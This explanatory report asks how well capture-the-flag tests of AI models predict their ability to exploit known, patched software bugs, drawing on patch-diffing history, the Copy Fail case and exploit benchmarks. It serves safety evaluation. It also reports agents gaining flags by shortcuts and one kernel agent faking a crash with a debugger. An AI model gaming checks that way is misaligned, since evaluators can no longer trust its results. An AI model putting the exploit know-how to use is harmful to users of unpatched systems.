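# Exploiting known, patched bugs: how closely it resembles capture-the-flag tests of AI

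## What a patch reveals and what a capture-the-flag task supplies

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or taking control of the machine. A patch is the change that removes the flaw. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the software's maintainers do not know of it or have not fixed it. It is an n-day (sometimes called a "one-day") once they have disclosed or fixed it but some systems still run the old version. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that n-days cause a large share of real-world harm, because attackers can target the many systems that have not yet installed the fix.

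AI developers and government institutes often measure the hacking ability of AI models with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, exercises with a known solution in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and proves it by recovering a secret string, the flag. Anyone attacking an n-day (a known, patched bug) starts with similar knowledge, because the patch is evidence that a bug exists and the changed code shows roughly where it is. A model's CTF score may therefore be a better guide to the harm it could do with n-days than to the harm it could do by finding unknown bugs. The strength of this argument depends on how much the patch reveals and how much the CTF task supplies.

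### The life of one bug

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had a vulnerability called Copy Fail for about nine years. It arose from three code changes made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each unremarkable on its own, according to The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to ‘Copy Fail’ flaw*. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use it to take full control. Researchers at the security firm Theori found it with an AI scanning tool and reported it to the kernel's maintainers on 23 March 2026.

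Until that day the bug was a zero-day in the strictest sense, and it remained one for nine more days while the maintainers prepared a fix. On 1 April they added the fix to the kernel's main source code, which anyone can read. The bug was then an n-day, although hardly anybody had heard of it. It received its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 22 April. Theori announced it on 29 April, and a working exploit was public within 24 hours, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026).

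Most people don't install the kernel from source but use a distribution, a packaged version of Linux such as Ubuntu or Red Hat. On 30 April, CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, warned that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel (*High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)*, 2026). The first patches and workarounds reached users that same day. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and federal civilian agencies had until 15 May to apply the fixes (The Hacker News, 2026).

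The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its reaching users' systems. For Copy Fail, it began on 1 April. Willis (2025), writing for Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, calls the early part of such a delay the "upstream patch gap", when the original maintainers have a fix but the companies that build on their code have not yet adopted it. For Copy Fail, this part lasted about four weeks. During that time, users could not get a fixed kernel from their distributions, but attackers could read the fix and might work out what it was for. The rest of the gap lasts from the distribution's release of the fix until each machine's owner installs it, which some owners never do.

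### Reading the change

Patch diffing means comparing software before and after a fix to work out which bug the fix removed. With open-source software, the first step is to read the changed lines, which the maintainers publish in a public repository, often before they ship a release that contains them. Xiao and colleagues found a median of 19 days between publication and release for 18 fixes to the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and they consider Firefox fast for the industry.

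Closed-source software takes more work. Microsoft ships Windows fixes as compiled files, which contain machine instructions without the variable names and structure a programmer would read. The attacker runs a differencing program on the old and new files to list the functions that changed. Build tools rearrange code from one version to the next, so the program has to match functions by their logic, as Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) explains. Software makers usually change no more than the fix requires, which helps the attacker.

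They do, however, ship security fixes together with routine changes, and then a patch can be a very rough guide to where the bug is. *Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025) describes a Windows update that modified 3,791 kernel functions. The AI-based diffing tool that Dahan built at the internet company Akamai picked out the wrong ones. He writes that a human researcher can take weeks to get from a suspect file to an understanding of the bug.

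Microsoft releases most of its fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday, with a short advisory for each bug. It releases patches outside this schedule only for the most critical bugs and those already under attack. Attackers get the patches at the same time as everyone else and can start diffing them immediately. The following day is called "Exploit Wednesday" because attackers race to exploit the bugs before organisations install the fixes.

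Defenders also race to work out what a patch fixes, since they need to understand a bug to detect attacks on it. Errata Security's post recounts how the discoverers of the flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to publish any details. The post's author, who was writing detection rules for a security product, recovered the details from the patch anyway. Someone who has the file from before and after a patch can work out most of what a vague advisory leaves out.

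### From crash to campaign

An attacker who knows where a bug is still has to work out how to exploit it. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that triggers the bug, usually by crashing the program, without giving the attacker control. Xiao and colleagues count producing one among the hardest steps, because it requires locating the bug, understanding what triggers it and being able to trigger it on demand. They check PoCs with a differential test, in which the input must crash the unpatched version but not the patched one. The second condition rules out crashes caused by unrelated bugs.

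An exploit gains something the attacker should not have, such as the ability to run code of the attacker's choice or an administrator's rights. Operating systems and browsers have several layers of protection, so one exploit may not be enough, and attackers then combine several into an exploit chain. Copy Fail is an example of a bug that needs company. It works only for someone who can already run code on the machine, so an attacker from outside must first get in some other way. (Advisories and news reports often blur the terms. Several called the code that appeared after Copy Fail's disclosure a "proof of concept", but it gave its user full control and was therefore an exploit.)

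In a campaign, attackers use exploits against actual victims. They have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which takes time and money. Xiao and colleagues leave these steps out of their tests because, they argue, a shortage of expertise has historically held up exploit development more than any other step. That is a reasonable basis for studying exploits first, but a success in their tests is a working exploit in a laboratory, with no victim and nobody watching for an intruder.

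### Automation before language models

Computer scientists automated part of the way from patch to exploit long before language models could write code. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues published *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, which defines the task exactly. Let P be the old program and P′ the patched one, and let φ be a safety policy, a rule that labels a program's behaviour on a given input safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x such that

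φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

This has the same form as the differential test, posed as a search problem.

The method relies on a common kind of patch, which adds a check to refuse inputs that the vulnerable program wrongly accepted. The new check shows where the bug is and which inputs are dangerous, since those are the ones that fail it. Brumley and colleagues used an existing differencing tool to find the added checks. Their system then expressed the conditions for reaching and failing a check as a logical formula, and a solver looked for an input that satisfied it. Finally, the researchers ran the unpatched program on that input to see whether it violated the safety policy.

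They tried this on five Microsoft programs and succeeded with all five, usually within a few minutes. The fastest case took under 30 seconds, including the time to compare the files. No single variant of the method worked on every program. Analyzing one recorded run worked for three, analyzing many possible paths without running the program worked for two, and combining both approaches worked for four. The team knew of no public exploit for three of the five bugs. They concluded that anyone who has received a patch should be assumed to have an exploit, and they suggested, among other remedies, sending patches out encrypted and releasing the key once most machines had a copy.

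The method has considerable limits. It needs a fix that adds a check, so it doesn't cover a patch that enlarges a memory buffer instead. Five programs are too few to say how often it would work in general, and Brumley and colleagues do not claim that it always would. They also define "exploit" broadly, as any input that breaks the safety policy, even if it only causes a crash.

Errata Security based its criticism on that definition. Its post divides the work of a human exploit writer into five steps and argues that the paper automates only one, which rarely takes an expert more than a couple of minutes. The criticism is probably right about the labour saved, though it rests on one practitioner's experience, but it understates the results. In three of the five cases, the team went on to take control of the program by launching the attack repeatedly. In a fourth, the generated input exposed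 protected files, and in the fifth it only froze the machine.

According to the post's estimate, the chances were already good that a person somewhere would have a working exploit for a major new vulnerability within 24 hours of the patch.

The attacks that defenders remember came more slowly. Microsoft patched the flaw behind WannaCry on 14 March 2017, and the attack began 59 days later, on 12 May. WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Every infected organisation in England's National Health Service had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most infected devices ran a version that Microsoft still supported, and the health service's technology body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch.

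Those 59 days show how long a fix can go uninstalled, but they are a poor measure of how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. The attackers used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, as Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* noted days after the attack, so nobody had to work backwards from the fix.

The time to exploit is the interval from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation, and it is negative when exploitation came first. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to be exploited. This need not contradict the estimate of 24 hours, because major flaws draw the most skilled teams, and a team can have an exploit long before anyone detects its use.

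### The comforts of a capture-the-flag task

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses CTF tasks at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. It gives the model several attempts at each task, limits how much text the model may process, and records how often the model retrieves the flag. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

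The main advantage a capture-the-flag solver has over someone hunting for zero-days is that the solver can usually assume a solution exists, because somebody designed the weakness for others to find. Real software may contain no usable bug, and a person who has searched it for a week without success cannot tell whether they missed a bug or there was none to find. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that some tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a collection for testing AI models, were unsolvable because they lacked essential files. Such defects lower scores for reasons unrelated to skill.

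Capture-the-flag tasks are also small in scope. A typical task presents one program or service with little in it besides the puzzle, so there is not much search uncertainty, the problem of not knowing where in the code a bug lies. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that even its expert tasks "only test specific skills in isolation", so it also runs a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. *CTFExplorer* (2026) widens the scope by placing vulnerable services from 40 web tasks on one virtual machine without telling the AI what they are. The model must then decide which targets to pursue, which it doesn't have to do when each task is presented separately.

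Finally, the flag lets a program check whether the attack worked, so a model cannot pass off an imagined success as a real one. *PACEbench* (2025) uses flags in more realistic scenarios, hiding a freshly generated one in a place such as a database entry for the model to find and submit. But a correct flag shows only that the model obtained it, not how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces what six models did on four sets of CTF tasks. The median share of flags they won by genuine exploitation ranged from 62% on the Cybench benchmark to 86% on CTFTiny. They got the rest by shortcuts, so a raw score can overstate skill as well as understate it.

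### Why a test score can support a release

Evaluators can't responsibly let a model attack a hospital's network to learn whether it could do damage there, so they use a proxy evaluation, a cheap test whose score stands in for a capability that is expensive or dangerous to measure directly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains that capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks suit this purpose because evaluators can build them for many skills and levels of difficulty and score them automatically.

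Developers then use the scores in an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because tests show it cannot do the harmful task even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues give an example in which a model helps someone with no security training find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They divide this threat into discovery and exploitation and assign a suite of CTF tasks to each. The threshold is the performance of the next tier of attacker, the "cybersecurity apprentice". If the model cannot raise the untrained person to that level on the tasks, the developer may conclude that the threat is not a concern.

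That conclusion depends on how well the tasks match the threat. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the tasks resemble the steps of the real attack or otherwise predict success at it, and they warn that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick tasks on which the model does badly. Low scores on CTF tasks are fairly persuasive because the tasks offer a small target and a guaranteed solution. A model that fails with these advantages is unlikely to do better on a large target without the guarantee, provided that the testers tried hard to bring out its abilities. High scores are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on how many of the same advantages the real attacker has. An attacker with a new patch has more of them than one looking for a zero-day.

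Developers of the strongest models no longer argue that their models are too weak to be dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats its models as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it still reports that they fall short of that level in AI self-improvement. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's definition of that threshold covers a model that can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. A CTF score can no longer support a claim that such a model is harmless, and is useful only for helping to forecast which kinds of attack the model makes easier.

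## Which uncertainties a patch removes and which remain

Four things have to go right before an attacker gets any use out of a bug. The target must contain a usable bug in the first place (E, for existence). The attacker must then locate it (L), trigger it (T) and turn the trigger into an exploit (X). Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the chance of completing all four is a product of conditional probabilities:

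P(success) = P(E) · P(L|E) · P(T|L) · P(X|T)

Here P(L|E) is the probability of locating the bug if there is one, P(T|L) the probability of triggering it once located, and P(X|T) the probability of getting from the trigger to an exploit.

An attacker with no prior knowledge faces all four terms. A low P(E) means existence uncertainty, where the attacker doesn't know whether the target contains a usable bug, and a low P(L|E) means search uncertainty. A patch pushes both terms towards 1, because somebody has already found a bug and published the change that removed it. That leaves roughly P(T|L) · P(X|T). A CTF exploitation task measures much the same thing, because its designers have put a bug in a small amount of code.

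As an invented example, suppose a program has a 30% chance of containing a usable bug, and an AI model has a 10% chance of locating it, a 60% chance of then triggering it, and a 40% chance of then turning it into an exploit. Without a patch, the model succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.7%. With a patch, the first two probabilities might rise to 1 and 0.95, which makes the chance of success 1 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 23%. That is about 32 times higher, with no change in the model's skill.

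The 0.7% is for one target. An attacker who doesn't care which target they hit can try 100 similar programs, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%. P(E) also depends on what counts as the target. It may be low for a small network service, but it is surely close to 1 for the whole Linux kernel, where nearly all the difficulty is in the search.

### Why the ranking of models can change

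Evaluators often care less about the exact probability than about which of two models is more dangerous. P(E) is a property of the target and is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect that comparison, but P(L|E) does. In the next example, which also uses invented numbers, model A is better at exploiting bugs and model B is better at finding them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of triggering and exploiting a located bug | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% |
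| Chance of locating a bug without a patch | 2% | 10% |
| Overall success with a patch | 23% | 14% |
| Overall success without a patch | 0.14% | 0.45% |

A test that covers only triggering and exploitation ranks A above B. That ranking is right for attacks on patched bugs, where both models have a 95% chance of locating the flaw, but wrong for unknown bugs, where B is three times as likely to succeed. Real models may not differ in this way, since a model that is good at exploiting bugs is often good at finding them too, but we can't tell from a score that leaves out the search.

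The ranking argument therefore holds only if P(L|E) is high for every model compared, not just on average, so that differences in searching skill don't affect the ranking.

### What a patch shows about the trigger

Both examples assume a patch doesn't change the model's chance of triggering the bug, which is too simple. A patch often shows which condition the old code mishandled, and the automatic method of Brumley and colleagues depended on this. If a patch raised P(T|L) from 0.6 to 0.7 in the first example, the overall chance would rise from 23% to 27%. But an attacker who finds a bug by searching has usually understood it by then, so their P(T|L) may be high as well.

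Patches vary a lot in how much they help an attacker. A fix sometimes comes with a test that triggers the old bug, which shows the attacker how to do it. In *PoCEvolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined the patches for 26,803 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and found that 70.2% contained no test files. They also describe a small JavaScript package whose fix made the type of bug obvious. An earlier AI tool still failed to trigger the bug, because each of its attempts met some of the requirements but missed another.

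The message that developers attach to a change can help too. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, gave an AI agent the fixes for 100 Linux kernel bugs and asked it to trigger each bug on the unpatched kernel. Only 8 of the 100 messages gave concrete steps for doing so. In another 79, the developers acknowledged a problem but didn't explain how to reproduce it. In the remaining 13, they didn't acknowledge a problem, and presented the change as a simplification, for instance. The agent triggered 56 of the bugs in its first run, and fewer when the researchers withheld the messages.

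The agent's failures support the claim that a patch largely settles where the bug is. The agent often set breakpoints, which pause a program when it reaches a chosen line, and in all 29 failed runs where it did so, the kernel reached at least one. Pu and colleagues conclude that getting to the relevant code was usually not the obstacle. They then examined 13 bugs that the agent never triggered under any conditions. In 8 cases it had misunderstood the cause of the bug, in 3 something was wrong with the test environment, and in 2 it could not get the timing right.

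A patch can also mislead, as it did in one of the 8. The message and the changed code both referred to one kind of data structure, so the agent spent its effort trying to corrupt that. The bug corrupted a related structure that neither mentioned. The agent looked in the right place but misunderstood what happened there, so the failure belongs to T, not L.

### How close a patched bug comes to a prepared exercise

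| | CTF task | Patched bug | Unknown bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a bug exist? | Yes, by design | Almost certainly, but it may be harmless | Uncertain |
| How much code is there to search? | Usually one small program | The changed code, once the attacker knows which change is the fix | The whole program |
| Is there a solution? | Usually, because the designers made one | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
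| What confirms success? | The flag | A comparison of the old and new versions | The attacker's own tests |
| Does the attacker know the environment? | Yes | In the laboratory, but often not at the victim's | In the laboratory, but often not at the victim's |

The patched bug is close to the CTF task on existence, location and confirmation. It differs most on solvability, because a CTF designer more or less promises that the bug can be exploited, while a maintainer who fixes a bug makes no such promise.

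Researchers can restore the promise that a solution exists by choosing bugs that somebody has already exploited. Pu and colleagues took theirs from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards people for demonstrating exploits against the Linux kernel, for this reason. Their 56% success rate is therefore for bugs with a known solution, and the rate for kernel fixes picked at random would probably be lower.

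### The differential test as a flag

A differential test runs the same input on the unpatched and patched versions of the software. Like a flag, it lets a program confirm success without human judgement, and anyone with both versions can run it. But a flag proves that the attacker reached the goal, while a differential test on a crash proves only that the crash depends on something the patch changed, and the crash may be useless to an attacker.

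Xiao and colleagues tested exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine by putting a random secret in a file that scripts running in the engine should be unable to read. An exploit counted only if it read the secret on the vulnerable version and failed to do so on the patched one.

Such a check lets a model work by trial and error. The agent Pu and colleagues tested built an average of about five versions of its input for each bug it triggered, and only 6 of its 56 successes came on the first try. Someone hunting for unknown bugs can also recognise a crash, but has less reason to try again after a failure, since there may be no bug to find.

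A differential test can give the wrong result. Xiao and colleagues compared one Firefox release with the next, and 15 of their 18 bugs were fixed in the same release. An input that crashed only the older version might therefore have triggered a different bug from the one the model was targeting, so the researchers checked the exploits for duplicates. Pu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the kernel as it was one change before the fix. The distinction matters little to an attacker, who can use either bug. Models can also cheat. In four cases, Pu and colleagues' agent used a debugger to interfere with the running kernel and cause an artificial crash, which the researchers counted as a failure.

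No laboratory comparison can confirm that the exploit works against a particular victim, who may run another version, use other settings or have additional protections. Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, using versions that report memory errors as soon as they occur. An attacker can build the same test system, but the victim's machine won't be set up that way.

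### Fixes for harmless bugs

A patch shows that somebody thought the code needed changing, but the old code may not have been exploitable. If it wasn't, P(E) is zero for that patch, even if the change clearly shows where the suspected flaw was.

Labels on supposed security fixes are more reliable when the fix has a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026), security experts reviewed 200 code changes from the collections that researchers use to train detection tools. The experts agreed with the label for 91% of the supposed fixes with a CVE number, but judged only 28.8% of those without one to be fixes for something reasonably exploitable.

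Replacing 1 with 0.288 in the first example lowers the result from 23% to under 7%, still about nine times the chance without a patch. The correction is small for catalogued bugs. Harmless fixes therefore weaken the argument mainly for changes that nobody has announced as security fixes. They don't change the ranking of models, because no model can exploit a harmless bug.

Expert opinion about which bugs are exploitable may also be unreliable. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows bugs that Xiao and colleagues tested. Their strongest model triggered 13 of the 14. The ratings concern exploitation, not crashes, so this alone does not refute them. But the model also gained full control of the machine through one of the bugs rated "unlikely".

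### Silent fixes

The argument is weakest when the attacker does not know which change is the fix. Maintainers often publish a security fix without mentioning security, which is called silent fixing. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixseeker* that coordinated disclosure guidelines recommend this to avoid alerting attackers before users can update. Their example is a critical Linux bug that the maintainers fixed in March 2017 but did not disclose until September.

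Delays of this kind are normal, though usually shorter. In a sample limited to catalogued bugs with a link to a patch on GitHub, Tran and colleagues found that 97.1% had a public fix before their public announcement. The median delay was 18 days and the mean was 147, so a minority of fixes must have gone unannounced for a very long time. Some fixes are never announced, and the security researcher Spaceraccoon calls the bugs behind them "never-days" in *Discovering Negative-Days with LLM Workflows*.

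Until the announcement, the attacker has to pick the fix out of a stream of ordinary changes, so search uncertainty returns. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel has over 1.4 million recorded changes and 9,981 catalogued vulnerabilities, which is very roughly one fix in every 140 changes.

Several studies have measured how well AI can spot security fixes among other code changes, with mostly poor results. Loose and colleagues trained 270 models on collections totalling more than 180,000 changes. When false alarms were limited to 0.5% of ordinary changes, every model that saw only the code missed at least 80% of the security fixes. At the Linux ratio, about 100 of every 14,000 changes would be security fixes, and such a model would find at most 20 of them while raising about 70 false alarms.

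General-purpose language models did no better in *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The agents wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary changes on average, which would mean almost 2,000 false alarms in the same 14,000 changes. Another set-up gave the models extra information, including the CVE number where one existed. Although a CVE number almost gives away the answer, average accuracy rose only from 54% to 57%. An older specialised tool reached 75% accuracy but wrongly flagged 46% of ordinary changes.

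Even these figures may overstate how well the tools work. Storhaug and colleagues found that scores rise by as much as 95% when researchers test the tools on randomly chosen changes, most of which look nothing like a security fix.

There are also reasons to think a capable attacker would do better. Han and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. The models that Loose and colleagues trained saw each change alone or with limited surrounding code. In a sample of missed fixes with reliable labels, these researchers found that 54% had no decisive evidence in the changed lines. An agent that can explore the whole program might find that evidence elsewhere. Loose and colleagues also tried stronger models, but Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly gave the correct CVE number or change identifier when shown only a code change. It had apparently seen the answers in training, so the test could not measure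 its skill.

Most real changes also come with a commit message, and models rely on it heavily. Loose and colleagues found that a model trained on the messages alone did almost as well as one that also saw the code. The message helps an attacker only when the maintainers reveal the flaw in it, through carelessness or candor, since a silent fix leaves out those clues.

Spaceraccoon's own monitoring system uses a language model to check whether each new change in ten open-source projects fixes a vulnerability. According to *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert*, it flagged 152 changes in three months. Of these, 47 matched catalogued vulnerabilities, a separate AI agent confirmed another 64, and 41 were false alarms, mostly from changes whose messages gave no context. The system flagged 35 of the catalogued bugs before their public announcement, by two days on average and almost 27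 at most. It costs $5 to $10 a week to run. The post doesn't report how many fixes the system missed, so these results can't be compared directly with the 80% above.

People can do this without any such system. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that InfoQ (2026) describes as an extension of the Copy Fail class of bug. Kim and the kernel's security team intended to keep it secret until 12 May, but a fix for one of the flaws was already public. An outsider who knew nothing about the embargo read another developer's public remark that the fix resembled Copy Fail, recognised the flaw and published attack code on 7 May (Openwall, 2026). "Anyone can read code commits," he told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). But he had a strong hint, because a similar bug had been in the news the week before.

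Kernel developers seem to have concluded that secrecy no longer helps them much. According to Antipov (2026), in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*, they now fix bugs found with AI in the open and withhold only the exploit details from the accompanying message. In terms of the four steps, they have largely given up protecting L and are trying to protect T and X.

Silent fixing affects the two halves of the argument differently. The claim that a patch raises the attacker's chances still holds. Even if a model recognises only one fix in five, the attacker's chance of success in the first example is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 4.6%, compared with 0.7% without a patch. False alarms are also cheap to discard. Pu and colleagues' agent spent about $4 per bug, so trying to trigger all 90 flagged changes in the Linux example would cost a few hundred dollars.

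The claim about ranking doesn't hold during the silent period, because models differ in how well they recognise fixes and a CTF exploitation task doesn't measure that skill. The claim holds again once the maintainers publish a description of the bug, because matching a description to a change is much easier. A system Storhaug and colleagues built for this found up to 98% of the right changes, although it also flagged some wrong ones.

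### Updates with many changes

Closed-source software raises a similar problem. The vendor announces that an update fixes certain bugs, but the update may change thousands of functions, as in the Windows case Dahan described. The security firm Bishop Fox reports that experts can spend days or weeks going through the changes in a complex application, particularly when the advisory is vague.

Compiled software is also harder for AI models to read. Li and Li (2025), in *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection*, tested 19 models on 19,448 samples from compiled programs. Models trained on pseudo-code, a reconstruction that resembles the original source, were on average 17 percentage points more accurate than models trained on machine instructions. An attacker can produce pseudo-code with standard tools, so part of this difficulty is easy to remove.

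Recent results suggest that strong models can cope with the uncertainty that remains. Xiao and colleagues gave models the old and new Windows files, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's public advisory. The best model triggered 18 of 21 bugs (86%) within three attempts each, and it must have located at least that many, since it could not trigger a bug without locating it. The two weakest models triggered 13. Some of the difference may be due to how well the models locate bugs, so updates with many changes probably make a CTF score a slightly worse guide to how models rank on patched bugs. Even with such updates, the attacker has far less to search than without a patch. An update that fixes several bugs also gives the attacker several chances, and exploiting one bug may be enough.

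### Second bugs and real victims

Modern protections can make a single bug insufficient for an attack. The Record reports that, by Kim's account, the two Dirty Frag flaws gave a reliable attack only when combined. A complete attack on Firefox likewise needs a second bug to escape the browser's sandbox.

Whether the argument still holds depends on whether the second bug also has a public patch. If it does, the attacker must succeed twice, and with the invented numbers the chance is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%. If the second bug is unknown, the attacker must find it from scratch, and the chance falls to 0.23 × 0.007, or less than 0.2%. The argument then fails, because the hardest part of the attack is the kind of search that a patch was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument holds for targets that one patched bug can compromise, and for those where the attacker can find patches for every bug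 in the chain.

An exploit that works in the laboratory may still fail on the victim's machine. *LLMBisect* (2025) notes that a PoC written for one version of a program often fails on another because of subtle differences between them. The attacker must also find an unpatched victim and evade any detection rules that defenders have derived from the patch. A zero-day has an advantage here, because defenders have no such rules for a bug they don't know about.

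One could add a fifth term to the product to account for all of this. It would lower the probability of real harm for every kind of attack, and CTF tasks reveal little about it. A CTF score is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many victims a model's users could reach with a patched bug, though it can still indicate which model would produce the exploit more often.

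## Experiments that vary how much the AI is told about the bug

To measure how much a patch or an advisory helps, researchers can set an AI model the same bug twice, once with the information and once without. Let R be the success rate with the information divided by the success rate without it. The evaluators know that a bug is present, so P(E), the chance that the target contains a usable bug, is 1. If the information told the model only where the bug was, the chances of triggering and exploiting it would be the same both times and would cancel, which leaves

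R = 1 / P(L|E).

The value 1/R is a rough minimum for the share of bugs a model can locate on its own, because most hints also help it trigger the bug, which raises R. An R of 10 would therefore mean that the model can locate at least roughly one bug in ten unaided.

### GPT-4 with and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 used a terminal, a browser and web search to try to exploit 15 known vulnerabilities in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. With a public description of the bug, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the description it exploited one (7%), so R was very large, at 13. Nine other models exploited none of the vulnerabilities, even with the descriptions.

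Search accounts for only part of that gap. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases without the description. If the description had supplied only the location, R would have been about 3. But GPT-4 exploited only one of the five bugs it identified, so the rest of the gap arose after the search. Either the descriptions also made the bugs easier to trigger and exploit, or the search left GPT-4 too little room to finish. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 was limited by how much text it could handle at once, because the agent took about as many actions without the description (21 on average) as with it (24).

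These results rest on so few bugs that one more success without the descriptions would have halved R to 6.5. The 87% figure includes any bug exploited in at least one of five attempts, and GPT-4 succeeded in only 40% of single attempts. Catalogue descriptions can name the input an attacker has to manipulate, and the agent could have found other people's write-ups or exploits through its web search. Memorised exploits are a smaller worry, because GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 bugs that became public after its training data ended.

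The 7% depended on the agent's design as well as on the model. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) used a planning agent that explored the target and sent out sub-agents to try different kinds of attack. On 14 real vulnerabilities, with no descriptions, the team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier designs.

### Which bugs count as a success

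Later benchmarks used more bugs, but they differ in what an agent without a hint has to find. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent designs, all running GPT-4o, on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. In the zero-day setting, the agent got access to the application and a list of eight acceptable goals, such as reading a secret database table. The one-day setting added the catalogue's description of the bug.

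The results section reports success rates of up to 13% without the description and 25% with it, so R is about 1.9. But the paper's introduction gives 13% as the one-day figure, which would bring R close to 1. Both values of R are far below 13.

One reason is that CVE-Bench accepts any route to one of the eight goals. One design, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions than with them because it found easier bugs than the ones described. In a payroll application, for instance, it got in through the login form and never used the flaw for which the application was included in the benchmark. That would work just as well for a real attacker, but it means the experiment doesn't always compare attempts on the same bug, which lowers R.

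*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the opposite rule. It uses 1,507 memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, from 188 open-source projects. The agent's PoC must pass a differential test, so an agent fails the task if it finds a different bug that the fix didn't remove, however serious that bug is. Agents produced 759 PoCs that crashed the patched version, and some of these led the researchers to at least nine bugs that nobody had reported before.

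GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the target bugs when given only the code and 9.4% when also given a description, so R is 2.7. Crediting other bugs would have raised the code-only figure more, so this R probably overstates how much a description helps someone who would accept any bug.

CVE-Bench also shows that agents given a description of a bug still have more searching to do than in a CTF task. An agent designed for CTF tasks, where the target is clear, exploited only 2.5% of the bugs in the one-day setting. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions often being brief, so that agents still had to explore.

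### What each extra hint adds

CyberGym has four levels of information:

- Level 0 gives the agent the unpatched code and nothing else.
- Level 1 adds a description, typically about 24 words long, of the bug's approximate location, type and cause.
- Level 2 adds the record of a crash, with the functions and line numbers involved.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code, to imitate an attack on an n-day.

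Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 did much better at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1. The best result in their paper was GPT-5's 22.0%, at level 1 on a sample of 300 bugs.

AI developers have since adopted CyberGym for testing new models, but a score at one level can't show how much the information given to the model helped. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), for example, uses only level 1, on the grounds that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. That is sensible for measuring skill, but predicting attacks on n-days requires measuring how much the leaked information helps, since every attacker with a patch benefits from it.

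No level gives the agent a patch without a description, which is what an attacker has after a silent fix. The researchers also removed bugs whose commit messages had too little information about the flaw. Pu and colleagues came closer to testing a silent fix when they withheld the commit messages from their kernel agent, which did worse without them.

*AgentCyberRange*, a June 2026 benchmark by Liu, Dai and colleagues, adds information about a bug's location and then its type at successive levels. Agents attacked 15 web applications containing 110 bugs, from the outside and without the source code. At the first level, the agent knew only the application's address. At the second, it also knew which pages were vulnerable, and at the third, it also knew the type of bug on each page.

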